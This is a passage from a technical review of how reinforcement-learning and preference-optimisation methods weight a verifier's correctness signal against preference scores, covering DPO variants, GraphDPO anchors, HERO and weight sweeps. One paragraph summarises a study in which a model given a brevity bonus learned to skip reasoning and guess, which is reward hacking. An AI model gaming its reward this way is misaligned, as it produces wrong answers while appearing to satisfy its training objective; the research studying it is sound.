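| None | 55.6% | 12.5% | 77.8% |
| Likelihood term alone | 65.2% | 16.8% | 79.8% |
| DPO alone | 61.8% | 12.4% | 82.8% |
| Both | 73.1% | 17.7% | 84.8% |

The combination's gain was slightly larger than the sum of the two parts' separate gains on GSM8K and MATH, and exactly equal to it on ARC-Challenge. The likelihood term accounted for most of the gain on MATH, and DPO for most of it on ARC-Challenge. A model trained with the likelihood term first and DPO afterwards scored 60.3% on GSM8K and 10.5% on MATH, lower than both the combination and likelihood training alone.

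Likelihood displacement explains only some of the improvement. On GSM8K, correct solutions became less likely under DPO alone and more likely once Pang and colleagues added the likelihood term. On the other two tests, DPO alone left the probability of correct solutions almost flat, yet adding the term still improved accuracy, so it must do more than keep that probability from falling. The DPO term matters too, because likelihood training alone raised the probability of wrong solutions almost as much as that of correct ones, while the combined loss made wrong solutions less likely.

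This experiment used the verifier, rather than human preferences, to label the preferred solution in each pair, so λ balances two terms that both depend on the verifier's labels. A value of λ that works here may not work for a loss that combines correctness with human preferences.

### How heavy is a weight of 1?

A likelihood term can also take over the training. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, worked out how strongly each part of the loss pushes up the log-probability of the chosen response. Together they push with a strength of

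β · σ(−m) + λ

where m is the margin inside the DPO loss. At β = 0.1 and λ = 1, the likelihood term pushes at least ten times as hard as DPO. DPO's push also fades as the margin grows, while the other stays constant, so a fixed λ gains influence as training goes on. Cho and colleagues warn that the model may then overfit and drift away from the starting model. They mapped the loss for a single pair of responses at four weights. At 0.01 and 0.1, DPO's fault remained; at 1, the loss favoured the intended behaviour; at 10, it pulled the model far from its starting point.

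Their calculation leaves out the division by length in Pang and colleagues' formula. For a 100-token solution and a nominal weight of 1, dividing by length cuts the likelihood term's push from 1 to 0.01. DPO's push is 0.05 at the start of training, so the division takes the likelihood term from twenty times DPO's initial push to a fifth of it. With the division, the two become equal only when the margin reaches about 2.2.

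Adding a likelihood term to DPO has had mixed results. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), DPO alone lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct's average score on seven common-sense and reasoning tests by 2.80 points, while DPO with the term raised it by 3.88. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), adding the term to repeated rounds of DPO on maths problems lowered accuracy. According to that paper, the term makes the model's output collapse towards fewer kinds of response, but helps when earlier supervised training has left the model substantially underfitted.

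That could account for Pang and colleagues' gains, since their model started at only 55.6%. But they also applied the combined loss to a model already trained with a likelihood loss on the correct solutions, and it reached the same 73.1%. Either that model was still underfitted, or the added term has some other benefit in their setting.

### How GraphDPO uses an anchor

GraphDPO, the method Liu and colleagues propose in *Beyond Pairs*, instead uses a correct solution as an anchor that competes with the wrong responses in a group.

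The verifier's scores sort the K rollouts for a prompt into classes. The loss ranks every rollout in a higher class above every rollout in a lower one and doesn't compare rollouts in the same class. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, from the programming benchmark APPS, two of eight programs pass all the tests, three pass 60% and three pass none, which gives three classes and 21 comparisons. A maths verifier returns only right or wrong, so it produces at most two classes.

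Each response has the score that DPO uses, s = β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ). For a response i that beats at least one other, the loss is

ℓ_i = −s_i + log( e^(s_i) + Σ e^(s_k) ), summing over every response k that i beats

This is the negative log of the probability of picking response i from a set made up of i and the responses it beats, if each is picked with probability proportional to e^s. With one winner and one loser, it reduces to the DPO loss. Every score is zero at the start of training, so a correct response that beats five wrong ones has a loss of log 6, or about 1.79. The graph loss, L_graph, is the average of ℓ_i over all the responses that beat at least one other.

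The anchor g has a loss of the same form:

L_anchor = −s_g + log( e^(s_g) + Σ e^(s_k) ), summing over every response k that is worse than the anchor

Liu and colleagues leave the anchor out of L_graph, and write the whole objective at training step t as

L = L_graph + λ(t) · L_anchor + λ_KL(t) · L_KL

The last term is the KL penalty, with a weight that first rises and then decays.

Pang and colleagues' term rewards increases in the absolute likelihood of a correct solution. The anchor loss depends only on differences between scores, so training can reduce it by making wrong responses less likely, even if the anchor also becomes less likely. The anchor alone therefore does not rule out likelihood displacement. It does provide a correct response to compare with the wrong ones, which matters most when the model has produced few or no correct responses of its own.

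On GSM8K, Liu and colleagues lowered λ linearly from 2.5 to 1.0 during training. They do not give the schedule for the other two benchmarks. They recommend starting between K/4 and K/3, which is 2.0 to 2.7 for eight rollouts, and found that accuracy varied little with the exact starting value. They reason that the anchor is a single response, while the graph loss draws on the whole group, so the anchor needs extra weight early on to produce a gradient of similar size. As the model improves, more of its own rollouts are correct and can serve the same purpose, so the weight falls to 1 to keep the anchor from dominating.

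### Accuracy with and without the anchor

Liu and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, a reasoning version for maths and an instruction-following version for code. The figures are averages and standard deviations over three seeds, with eight rollouts per prompt. MATH-500 is a 500-problem sample of the MATH test set.

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.89% | 32.80% | 44.22% |
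| GraphDPO without anchor | 92.42 ± 0.33% | 87.40 ± 0.20% | 72.93 ± 0.72% |
| GraphDPO with anchor | 92.75 ± 0.09% | 88.87 ± 0.61% | 73.76 ± 0.19% |
| Gain from anchor | 0.33 points | 1.47 points | 0.83 points |

Training without the anchor produced nearly all of the improvement over the starting model. On GSM8K, the anchor's gain amounts to four or five of the 1,319 test problems. Only the MATH-500 gain is clearly distinguishable from variation between seeds. It is about four times its standard error, while the other two gains are less than twice theirs.

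Liu and colleagues take the larger gain on MATH-500 as a sign that anchors matter more on harder problems. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in the number of training problems (1,000 for MATH and 7,473 for GSM8K) and in β (0.002 for MATH and 0.05 for GSM8K).

The number of rollouts made a bigger difference. On GSM8K, accuracy was as follows:

| Rollouts per prompt | Without anchor | With anchor | Gain |
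|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.78% | 91.81% | 3.03 points |
| 4 | 92.04% | 92.12% | 0.08 points |
| 6 | 92.13% | 92.65% | 0.52 points |
| 8 | 92.42% | 92.75% | 0.33 points |

The drop comes between two and four rollouts, with no clear trend after that. Uniform groups are a likely reason. If the model solves a problem 30% of the time, all rollouts are wrong in 49% of groups of two and 6% of groups of eight. Without an anchor, GraphDPO has nothing to compare in an all-wrong group. An anchor is therefore a low-compute substitute for extra rollouts. Two rollouts with an anchor came within 0.3 points of four rollouts without one.

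Liu and colleagues gave the same reference solutions to PRO to test whether the anchor could explain GraphDPO's lead over other methods. PRO is a listwise method, which trains on a full ranking of the responses and so orders even tied ones. With eight rollouts on GSM8K, it scored 88.3% with the solutions and 88.7% without. The comparison used one seed and the gap is about five test problems, so the result can't show that the solutions did harm. But the solutions are unlikely to be the source of GraphDPO's lead of almost four points, since they didn't improve PRO's score. Liu and colleagues conclude that the anchor helps mainly when there are few rollouts and that a larger group largely replaces it.

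#### What the reference solutions might teach

For the two maths benchmarks, Liu and colleagues used the datasets' reference solutions as anchors. They wrapped these solutions in the markers that the model places around its reasoning, to match its usual format, but the wording and method were still not the model's own.

Training may also have taught the model to be brief. Liu and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens on GSM8K and 2,000 on MATH, which is tight for a model built to reason at length. The starting model's score of 32.80% on MATH-500 may partly reflect answers that were cut off at the limit. If so, some of the gain came from learning to finish within the limit, and short reference solutions would help with that even if they taught no mathematics. Using the model's own correct rollouts as the anchor would separate the two effects.

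### Does the anchor make training more stable?

Liu and colleagues describe the anchor as a stabilizer, but the spread across seeds gives this mixed support. With the anchor, the standard deviation fell from 0.33 to 0.09 points on GSM8K and from 0.72 to 0.19 on APPS, while it rose from 0.20 to 0.61 on MATH-500.

Three runs with the anchor and three without are too few to show whether it changes the spread of scores. Even if it had no effect on the spread and scores followed a normal distribution, one standard deviation would be at least three times the other in about one comparison in five. The three observed ratios all lie between 3 and 4. The results are compatible with an anchor that makes training more stable on some tasks and less stable on others, but also with an anchor that has no effect on stability.

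Final scores test the schedule only indirectly, because its purpose is to stabilize early training. Comparing gradient norms or accuracy over the first few hundred updates, with and without the anchor, would test it more directly.

Liu and colleagues also report no run in which λ stayed constant, so their results don't show whether decaying it from 2.5 to 1.0 was better than keeping it at either value. Their comparison of starting weights doesn't show this either, because every run in it used the decay.

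### The anchor's weight in the formula and in the code

The code that Liu and colleagues published combines the losses differently from the written objective. Leaving out the KL term, and with n for the number of correct rollouts in a group that also contains wrong ones, the code computes a weighted average:

L = ( ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_n + λ · L_anchor ) / ( n + λ )

Each of the n correct rollouts has weight 1, so the anchor's share of the total weight is λ/(n + λ). In the written objective, the correct rollouts have a combined weight of 1 however many there are, so the anchor's share is λ/(1 + λ).

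| Correct rollouts | Formula, λ = 2.5 | Formula, λ = 1 | Code, λ = 2.5 | Code, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 71% | 50% | 71% | 50% |
| 3 | 71% | 50% | 45% | 25% |
| 6 | 71% | 50% | 29% | 14% |

In the code, the anchor's influence falls as the model produces more correct rollouts, even without the scheduled decay of λ. If λ stayed at 2.5, going from one correct rollout to six would cut the anchor's share from 71% to 29%. The entire scheduled decay, applied to a group with one correct rollout, lowers it only from 71% to 50%. Even with a constant λ, the anchor would therefore have more influence on problems the model finds hard than on those it has mastered. In contrast, Pang and colleagues' likelihood term, with a fixed weight, gains influence as DPO's gradient shrinks.

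The reason Liu and colleagues give for the starting weight fits the code better than it fits the formula. They say the weight should match the number of classes that a correct response beats, which they expect to grow with K. On a maths problem, that number is never more than one. But the code adds up the losses of the correct rollouts, and the number of correct rollouts does grow with K. A starting weight of 2.5 gives the anchor as much weight as two or three correct rollouts, and a final weight of 1 gives it as much weight as one rollout.

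The anchor was probably a minor part of the GSM8K objective from the start. The starting model solved 81% of the test problems, so a typical group of eight would contain six or seven correct rollouts, and the anchor's initial share would be closer to 28% than 71%. This may be another reason it added so little at that group size.

When every rollout is wrong, the anchor provides the whole loss. λ cancels out of the code's average, so a weight of 0.01 has the same effect as a weight of 10. In the written formula, λ still multiplies the anchor, so a higher weight means a larger update on the hardest prompts. Someone who implemented the formula would therefore train with a different objective from the code's, and a value of λ that worked with one might not work with the other.

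### Using a correct solution only when every rollout fails

In *Group Contrastive Policy Optimization*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained with GRPO and a verifier, and used a reference solution only when all 16 rollouts for a prompt were wrong. The reference solution replaces one of the failures and receives a reward of 1, while the others keep 0. GRPO's standardization then gives the reference solution an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, and each of the 15 remaining failures about −0.26. A lone correct rollout would receive the same advantage, so there is no separate weight to tune.

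The reference solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. Wu and colleagues sampled up to 32 solutions per problem, kept only complete ones with the right answer, and discarded problems with none. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy across ten maths benchmarks rose from 38.85% to 47.59%. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses no reference solutions, reached 44.70%.

Methods that relied more heavily on outside solutions did worse on this model. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average to 29.24%, and LUFFY, which mixes outside demonstrations into reinforcement learning, lowered it to 33.90%. This looks like over-constraint in Liu and colleagues' sense, with the small model trained to stay too close to solutions it would not have written itself. On an 8-billion-parameter model the differences were much smaller, with 64.20% for supervised fine-tuning, 66.47% for LUFFY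 and 67.01% for Wu and colleagues' method.

The method's lead over DAPO also shrank with model size, from 2.9 points on the smaller model to 0.7 on the larger. Wu and colleagues attribute the smaller model's larger gains to its lower success rate, which produces more groups in which every rollout is wrong and the reference solution is used.

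## How sensitive benchmark scores are to the weight

The direct way to measure the effect of the weight λ is to train the same model several times, varying only λ, and compare test scores. Such sweeps tend to be small side experiments in papers that propose some other way of combining the signals.

### The sweeps side by side

Tao and colleagues used plain weighted sums as baselines for their own method, as did Pronesti and colleagues. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) added λ times the verdict to each step's score from a process reward model. Liu and colleagues varied the starting weight of their anchor, so their λ multiplies a loss instead of a reward. The table converts every weight to λ and gives accuracy in percent.

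| Study and model | Test | λ | Accuracy at each λ | Preference score alone | Correctness alone | Training runs per λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | GSM8K | Various starting values | Best from 2.0 to 2.5, slightly lower at the extremes | – | – | Not stated |
| Tao and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | Average of four easily checked maths tests | 0.11, 1, 9 | 57.6, 58.7, 55.9 | 56.4 | 58.3 | Not stated |
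| Tao and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | HardVerify-Math | 0.11, 1, 9 | 60.2, 61.4, 60.4 | 57.2 | 61.0 | Not stated |
| Pronesti and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average of seven maths tests | 0.25, 1, 4 | 36.0, 37.5, 39.5 | 36.4 | 37.4 | 1 |
| Agrawal and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Instruct | Several maths tests | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | No consistent gain, some losses | – | – | Not stated |

HardVerify-Math is a set of 250 problems with answers that rule-based checkers often misjudge. Tao and colleagues label its column only "hard-to-verify", but the 73.2% they list there for their own method is its score on HardVerify-Math alone. The method's average over their two hard-to-verify tests is 66.3%.

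Changing the weight shifted average accuracy by 2.8 points on Tao and colleagues' easily checked tests and by 3.5 points in Pronesti and colleagues' sweep. Training itself had a much larger effect. The two models started at 48.2% and 28.0%, and even the worst weight produced roughly 70% of the best weight's improvement. The best weighted sum beat correctness alone by 0.4 points in one study and 2.1 in the other. In both studies, the worst weighted sum scored below either signal alone.

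In an early comparison reported in *Tulu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained open models built on Llama 3.1 with a verifiable reward and tried adding a reward model's scores to it. Adding the scores did not improve the results and seemed to introduce noise.

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, measured training speed. They had a language model compare the reasoning in the responses to each prompt, turned the comparisons into a score between 0 and 1, and added a multiple of it to the rewards for correctness and format. Over three seeds, Qwen3-8B needed about 10% fewer training steps on MATH to reach a given accuracy. The multiplier applies to the preference score, so λ is its inverse, and a multiplier of 0.1 would mean λ = 10. A small multiplier can still have a large effect, because GRPO's standardization cancels the multiplier whenever the other rewards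 are the same for the whole group. Kwok and colleagues introduced the score for such groups, which are common early in training, when every response to a hard prompt may be wrong.

### The plateau in the anchor's weight

Liu and colleagues found that GSM8K accuracy varied by less than 0.2 points for starting weights between 2.0 and 2.5. Accuracy was slightly lower at very small weights, which they attribute to under-use, and at very large weights, which they attribute to over-constraint early in training.

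The curve was likely to be flat. With eight rollouts per prompt, removing the anchor altogether lowered the score by only 0.33 points, so setting its weight too low could do little harm. The best range is also narrow in practice. In a group with six correct rollouts, raising the weight from 2.0 to 2.5 increases the anchor's initial share of the loss, as the published code computes it, from 25% to 29%. A sweep with two rollouts per prompt, where the anchor added 3.03 points, would have been more informative.

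This λ also doesn't control the overall weight on correctness, because the verifier's labels affect the rest of the loss too, as they do in Pang and colleagues' experiment. The sweep therefore gives little guidance on how to balance correctness against human preferences or a reward model.

### A peak at equal weights

Tao and colleagues' benchmark scores peak at λ = 1 and fall on either side. This supports a moderate weight only if λ = 1 was moderate, and it may not have been. They describe no rescaling of the reward model's scores before adding the correctness verdict, and the raw scores are large. In a run on hard-to-verify problems that used only the reward model's signal, the mean score rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps.

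They tested the reward model as a stand-in verifier by scoring 750 responses to HardVerify-Math and counting how many reached various thresholds, which gives a rough idea of the spread.

| | Scored at least 1 | Scored at least 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 91.7% | 62.4% |
| Incorrect responses | 46.4% | 18.1% |

If the scores in each row follow a normal distribution, the correct responses have a mean of about 9 and a standard deviation of about 6, and the incorrect ones have a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 7. The reward model then already scores correct responses more than 8 points higher on average, and λ = 1 adds one more point. The responses came from three models and many problems, so the spread within a single GRPO group, which is what matters in training, was probably smaller.

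If the scores were in fact used unscaled, the run at λ = 0.11 was practically a run on the reward model alone. It reached 57.6%, whereas the run that used only the reward model reached 56.4%. Two nearly identical training set-ups would then have ended 1.2 points apart, almost half the range of the sweep. It is also odd that the run at λ = 9, where correctness had the most influence, did worse than training on either signal alone.

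Tao and colleagues conclude that plain sums destabilize training. They may be right, but final accuracy at three weights is weak evidence because accuracy doesn't measure stability. On HardVerify-Math, scores at the three weights differ by 1.2 points, or three problems.

### A slope that depends on the test

Pronesti and colleagues' average rises steadily with λ, but the individual tests do not all follow it.

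| Test | Process reward model alone | λ = 0.25 | λ = 1 | λ = 4 | Correctness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.3 | 89.4 | 88.4 | 87.9 | 83.4 |
| MATH-500 | 67.9 | 59.8 | 67.8 | 68.1 | 64.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.4 | 14.1 | 14.3 | 18.5 | 18.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| AIME 2026 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 31.2 | 29.1 | 29.3 | 34.1 | 32.6 |
| AMC 2023 | 55.3 | 51.4 | 53.9 | 56.5 | 52.9 |

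GSM8K, the easiest test, is the only one on which the lowest weight scored best. Mixing the signals also helped most on this test. All three sums beat both single signals by at least 4.5 points, and the sums differ from each other by much less.

MATH-500 accounts for a third of the rise in the average between λ = 0.25 and λ = 4, because of one unusually low score. At λ = 0.25 the model scores 59.8% on MATH-500, well below the result with either signal alone, while at λ = 1 and λ = 4 it is level with the process reward model alone. The low score could be a real effect of mixing the signals or one unlucky run. Without MATH-500, the averages at λ = 0.25, 1 and 4 are 32.0%, 32.5% and 34.7%, so the rise from 0.25 to 1 almost disappears but the rise from 1 to 4 remains.

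Ranking is unlikely to explain the remaining rise, since λ = 1 already keeps wrong responses from outranking correct ones when preference scores lie between 0 and 1. But GRPO can still reinforce a wrong response whose preference score is far enough above the group's average. The lead it needs is λ times the pass rate:

| Pass rate | λ = 0.25 | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
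| 3/4 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 3.00 |

On hard training problems, a low weight lets through almost any wrong response that the reward model scores slightly above average, while on easy problems even λ = 1 blocks nearly all of them. This would be consistent with low weights reducing scores on the harder tests but not on GSM8K, although Pronesti and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### A sweep with no trend

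Agrawal and colleagues tried five values of the weight λ from 0 to 1 and found no consistent improvement. Accuracy fell in some cases as λ rose, notably on GSM8K and AMC. Some increase in accuracy would have been expected, because in their main comparison a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 67.7% on GSM8K with process scores alone and 71.1% with the verdict alone.

One possible reason is that the sweep stopped at λ = 1, below the range where Pronesti and colleagues saw the clearest gain. Another is how the verdict entered the reward. Agrawal and colleagues' method credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. If they kept that rule in the sweep, the verdict added 10λ to the first step of a correct ten-step solution and λ to its last, but 5λ to the first step of a correct five-step solution. Raising λ would then have favoured long solutions and early steps as well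 as correct answers.

λ also had no effect on prompts where every response was wrong. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, these made up 45.6% of MATH prompts before training and 39.9% after an epoch of ordinary GRPO.

### How much of this could be chance?

Benchmark scores at two weights can differ because of the answers that the researchers happened to sample, the random seed of the training run, or the particular problems in the test. Averaging over many answers reduces only the variation from sampling.

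Pronesti and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each maths question, so the standard error from sampling is at most about 1.2 points on a 30-problem AIME test with accuracy around 15%. The 4.2-point gap on AIME 2024 between λ = 1 and λ = 4 is therefore probably a real difference between those two trained models on those 30 problems. But a second training run at each weight might have closed the gap. Tao and colleagues report averages over eight seeds, but these appear to be seeds for generating answers from one trained model, so they don't show how much scores vary between training runs either.

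As already noted, one ranking method's scores on MATH-500 had a spread of 1.84 points. When Liu and colleagues repeated GRPO training with different seeds, they found standard deviations of 0.30 points on GSM8K and 1.18 on APPS. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points at the usual 5% significance level would require about two runs per weight if the standard deviation were 0.3, five if it were 1, and fifteen if it were 1.84. Nobody has reported repeated runs of the weighted sums, so we don't know which of these figures applies to them.

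The number of test problems also limits how precisely the weight's effect on scores can be measured. The last column of the table below gives the standard error of a single score when the model answers each problem once, at an accuracy typical of these studies.

| Test | Problems | Value of one problem | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 3.3 points | 6.5 points at 15% |
| HardVerify-Math | 250 | 0.4 points | 3.1 points at 60% |
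| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.2 points | 2.1 points at 68% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.08 points | 0.7 points at 92.5% |

Comparing two models on the same problems removes part of this error, because the same problems are hard for both. On a small test, though, a difference of one or two correct answers can still produce a large relative gain. In Agrawal and colleagues' main results, a relative gain of 49.93% on AIME comes from three correct answers instead of two. Averages can hide this problem because they usually give each test equal weight, regardless of its size. In Pronesti and colleagues' average, the 90 AIME problems count three times as much as the 1,319 problems in GSM8K.

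#### Random rewards and familiar problems

All the sweeps in the first table used Qwen models, which respond unusually to reinforcement learning. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 when the rewards were correct. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from random rewards.

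Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data may have included test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026) found that it could often complete a MATH-500 problem word for word from the first 60%, but could not do this with problems published after the model's release. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise links the gains from random rewards to memorization.

Pronesti and colleagues trained this same model and tested it on MATH-500, among other benchmarks. Gains that any reward would bring should appear at every weight, so they don't by themselves make scores change with the weight. They are more likely to hide such a change by making a bad weight look almost as good as a good one, which is another reason to be careful when interpreting plateaus on Qwen models.

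AIME 2025 and AIME 2026 are cleaner tests because their problems are newer than the model, which dates from 2024. Accuracy rose with λ from 4.7% to 6.2% on AIME 2025 and from 3.2% to 5.0% on AIME 2026. These gains are in the same direction as the rest of the sweep, but they are weak evidence because together they amount to about one extra problem out of 60.

Tao and colleagues also trained OctoThinker-8B, which is outside the Qwen family, but they report the sweep only for Qwen. Repeating the sweep on OctoThinker-8B would take little compute and would show whether the result is specific to Qwen.

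### Why some sweeps are flat and others slope

The contrast may come partly from the choice of test. Liu and colleagues found their plateau on GSM8K, where Pronesti and colleagues' sums also differed by only 1.5 points, with a slight advantage for low weights. If Pronesti and colleagues had tested only on GSM8K, they would have reported something close to a plateau, and their advice on the weight might have been the opposite of what their average suggests.

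The sweeps also cover different balances between correctness and preference, even where their values of λ look similar, so their curves could differ without contradicting each other. Suppose half the responses in a group are correct and the two signals are uncorrelated. If the preference score has a standard deviation of 0.25, which is plausible for scores between 0 and 1, increasing λ from 0.25 to 4 raises correctness's share of the reward variance from 20% to 98%. If the standard deviation is 6, as it might be for raw reward model scores, increasing λ from 0.11 to 9 raises that share from about 0.01% to 36%.

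How scores respond to the weight also depends on how easily the model can earn the other reward without solving the problem. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) combined correctness mostly with rewards for brevity or fast code, not with learned preferences. In one example, they gave Qwen3-1.7B a bonus for answers under 200 tokens. With equal weights, the model learned to skip the reasoning and guess. It gave an eight-token wrong answer to a problem that it solved in 205 tokens when trained on correctness alone. Lowering the weight on the other reward delayed this collapse but did not prevent it, and a weight that was safe at one model size failed at another.

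A simplified version of their model suggests why size matters. Suppose that one strategy always earns the brevity reward of 1 but never a correct answer, while the other tries to solve the problem, never earns the brevity reward, and succeeds with probability ρ. Their average rewards are 1 and λρ, so solving the problem pays better only if

λ > 1/ρ

The threshold is 1.1 for a model that succeeds 90% of the time and 10 for one that succeeds 10% of the time. If the shortcut's advantage on the second reward is only 0.3, as it might be with a learned preference score, the thresholds fall to 0.33 and 3.

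Benchmark scores would look flat across a sweep of weights that stays well above the threshold, but could drop steeply if the sweep crosses it. The threshold also changes with the success rate, so a developer who finds a plateau with a strong model and easy problems can't assume the same weight will be safe for a weaker model or a harder dataset.

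## Experiments that rank correctness above preference

A weighting of correctness against preference that suits one model and dataset may fail on another, so several research groups have designed rewards or training procedures that put correctness first. Their methods keep the preference signal but limit its role, and most use it only to rank responses that received the same correctness verdict.

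### An early version in Qwen2.5-Math

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, used such a rule to train a family of maths models at Alibaba. With p for the reward model's raw score and c for the verdict, their reward is

R = σ(0.5 · p) + (c − 1)

The function σ maps any score to a value between 0 and 1. A correct response therefore gets a reward between 0 and 1, and an incorrect one gets a reward between −1 and 0. Every wrong answer gets a lower reward than every right one, however highly the reward model scores it.

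GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so the −1 has no effect on training. The reward is therefore equivalent to a weighted sum of correctness and a squashed preference score, with λ = 1. Without the squashing, preference scores would be unbounded, and no fixed weight could guarantee that correct responses rank above incorrect ones.

The formula always gives a correct response a higher reward than a wrong one, but the gap can be small. A wrong response with a raw score of 6 gets a reward of −0.05, and a correct one with a raw score of −6 gets 0.05. If the group also contains a correct response scored 6 and a wrong one scored −6, the two correct responses get advantages of 1.22 and 0.06, and the two wrong ones get −0.06 and −1.22. Training then treats the middle two almost alike, although one is correct and the other is wrong.

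Such cases may have been uncommon, because Yang and colleagues trained the reward model to predict the verdict. They collected six responses to each of about 618,000 problems, labelled each response by its final answer, and trained the model to score the correct ones higher. They also kept only problems that earlier models had answered correctly in two to five of eight responses. With 32 rollouts per problem, groups with no correct response would at first have been extremely rare, so the reward model mostly graded responses in groups with mixed verdicts.

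The 7-billion-parameter model solved 83.6% of MATH problems after fine-tuning, against 55.4% for its base model. The fine-tuning also included supervised training on 2.5 million solutions, so it is unknown how much the formula contributed. Yang and colleagues used the factor of 0.5 in all their experiments, so they did not test whether squashing the scores more or less would work better.

### Confining the preference score to a narrow band

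HERO, the method that Tao and colleagues propose, keeps right and wrong answers further apart. It first rescales each preference score against the other responses in the group that received the same verdict:

u = ( p − lowest p ) / ( highest p − lowest p )

With h for half the width of the band, the reward is then

R = −h + 2h · u for an incorrect response

R = 1 − h + 2h · u for a correct response

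At h = 0.05, incorrect responses get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and correct ones between 0.95 and 1.05. Suppose a group has two correct responses with raw scores of 6 and 12, and three incorrect ones with −2, 3 and 8. The correct responses get 0.95 and 1.05, and the incorrect ones −0.05, 0 and 0.05. If the reward model had scored the last response 80 instead of 8, its reward would still be 0.05. Only the reward for the response that scored 3 would change, falling from 0 to about −0.04.

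Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems at a time, after a short round of supervised fine-tuning. Each cell in the table gives average accuracy on four easily checked tests, then on two tests whose answers are hard to check by rule. The fine-tuned model scored 48.2 and 47.1 before reinforcement learning.

| Training problems | Reward model alone | Verdict alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
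| Easily checked | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Half of each | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO came first in every comparison, but its lead varied widely. With hard-to-check training problems, it beat the reward model alone by only 1.7 points on the easily checked tests, and training on the verdict alone made the model slightly worse. Of the four easily checked tests, AMC accounted for more than half of HERO's 3.7-point lead over the verdict alone, and Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, for almost none.

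HERO's large gain on HardVerify-Math with Qwen did not carry over to OctoThinker-8B. After training on easily checked problems, Qwen scored 73.2% on that test with HERO and 61.0% with the verdict alone. When Tao and colleagues trained OctoThinker-8B the same way, it scored 28.4% with HERO and 31.6% with the verdict alone. HERO still led on OctoThinker's average over the easily checked tests, with 40.1% against 37.6%. After training on hard-to-check problems, HERO beat the verdict-only run on AMC with both models, by 16.8 points with Qwen and 11.9 with OctoThinker.

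The training curves also suggest that the graded scores helped. On easily checked problems, the average verdict on the training responses was about 0.63 by the end of the verdict-only run, while in the HERO run it reached 0.75 to 0.78. The model trained on both signals therefore earned more of the verifier's reward than the model trained on verdicts alone.

In the same curves, accuracy on MATH-500 at step 0 was 69.2% in one run and 72.8% in the other. Both runs started from the same model, so the 3.6-point gap can only come from noise in how accuracy was sampled. The final scores average over eight samplings and should be steadier.

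#### Where the graded scores help

To find out which half of the reward matters, Tao and colleagues graded only the correct responses, only the incorrect ones, both or neither.

| Graded responses | Four easily checked tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59.4 | 62.2 |
| Correct only | 60.3 | 65.2 |
| Incorrect only | 61.4 | 68.4 |
| Both | 62.0 | 73.2 |

They conclude that grading incorrect responses helps more. On the easily checked tests, the difference is 1.1 points. The run with no grading (59.4%) and the verdict-only run in the main results (58.3%) differ by just as much, though they should have been nearly identical. On HardVerify-Math, the difference is 3.2 points, or eight problems.

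The finding still makes sense, because when every response to a hard problem is wrong, there are no correct responses to grade, but the model can still learn from grades on the wrong ones. Some responses marked incorrect may also be right answers that the verifier wrongly rejected, and the reward model can score these higher than the others.

The width of the band had effects of a similar size. With easily checked training problems, accuracy on the four tests was 62.0% at h = 0.05, 60.3% at 0.1 and 59.4% at 0.2. With the mixed training set, it was 56.4%, 58.8% and 58.1%. On HardVerify-Math, too, the narrowest band was best after training on easily checked problems and the middle one was best after mixed training. Tao and colleagues attribute the difference to uniform groups, which they expect to be more common in the mixed set and to call for stronger grading.

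#### Does the per-prompt multiplier do anything?

HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a factor that grows with the spread of the reward model's scores, so prompts whose responses get widely different scores count for more. In the settings that Tao and colleagues list, the factor ranges from 0.4 to 3, and almost all of that change happens within one point of the running average spread. A prompt whose spread is one point above the average gets 2.99, and a prompt one point below it gets 0.41.

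GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation cancels any such multiplier. Tao and colleagues say that they used GRPO but not whether they kept the division. They report that the multiplier raised accuracy from 60.8% to 62.0% on the easily checked tests and from 69.4% to 73.2% on HardVerify-Math. If they kept the division, the runs with and without the multiplier followed the same procedure, and the differences in accuracy are due to chance.

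If they removed the division, the multiplier worked as described, but the benefit of grading is harder to explain. In an all-wrong group at h = 0.05, no advantage could exceed 0.1 before the multiplier, which is a fifth of the typical size in a group with half its responses correct. Updates would have been weakest in the groups where the graded scores are the only signal. With the division, such a group gets a full-size update however narrow the band is. The first reading therefore seems more likely, and it implies that chance alone can move these scores by one to four points.

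### Ranking responses instead of adding scores

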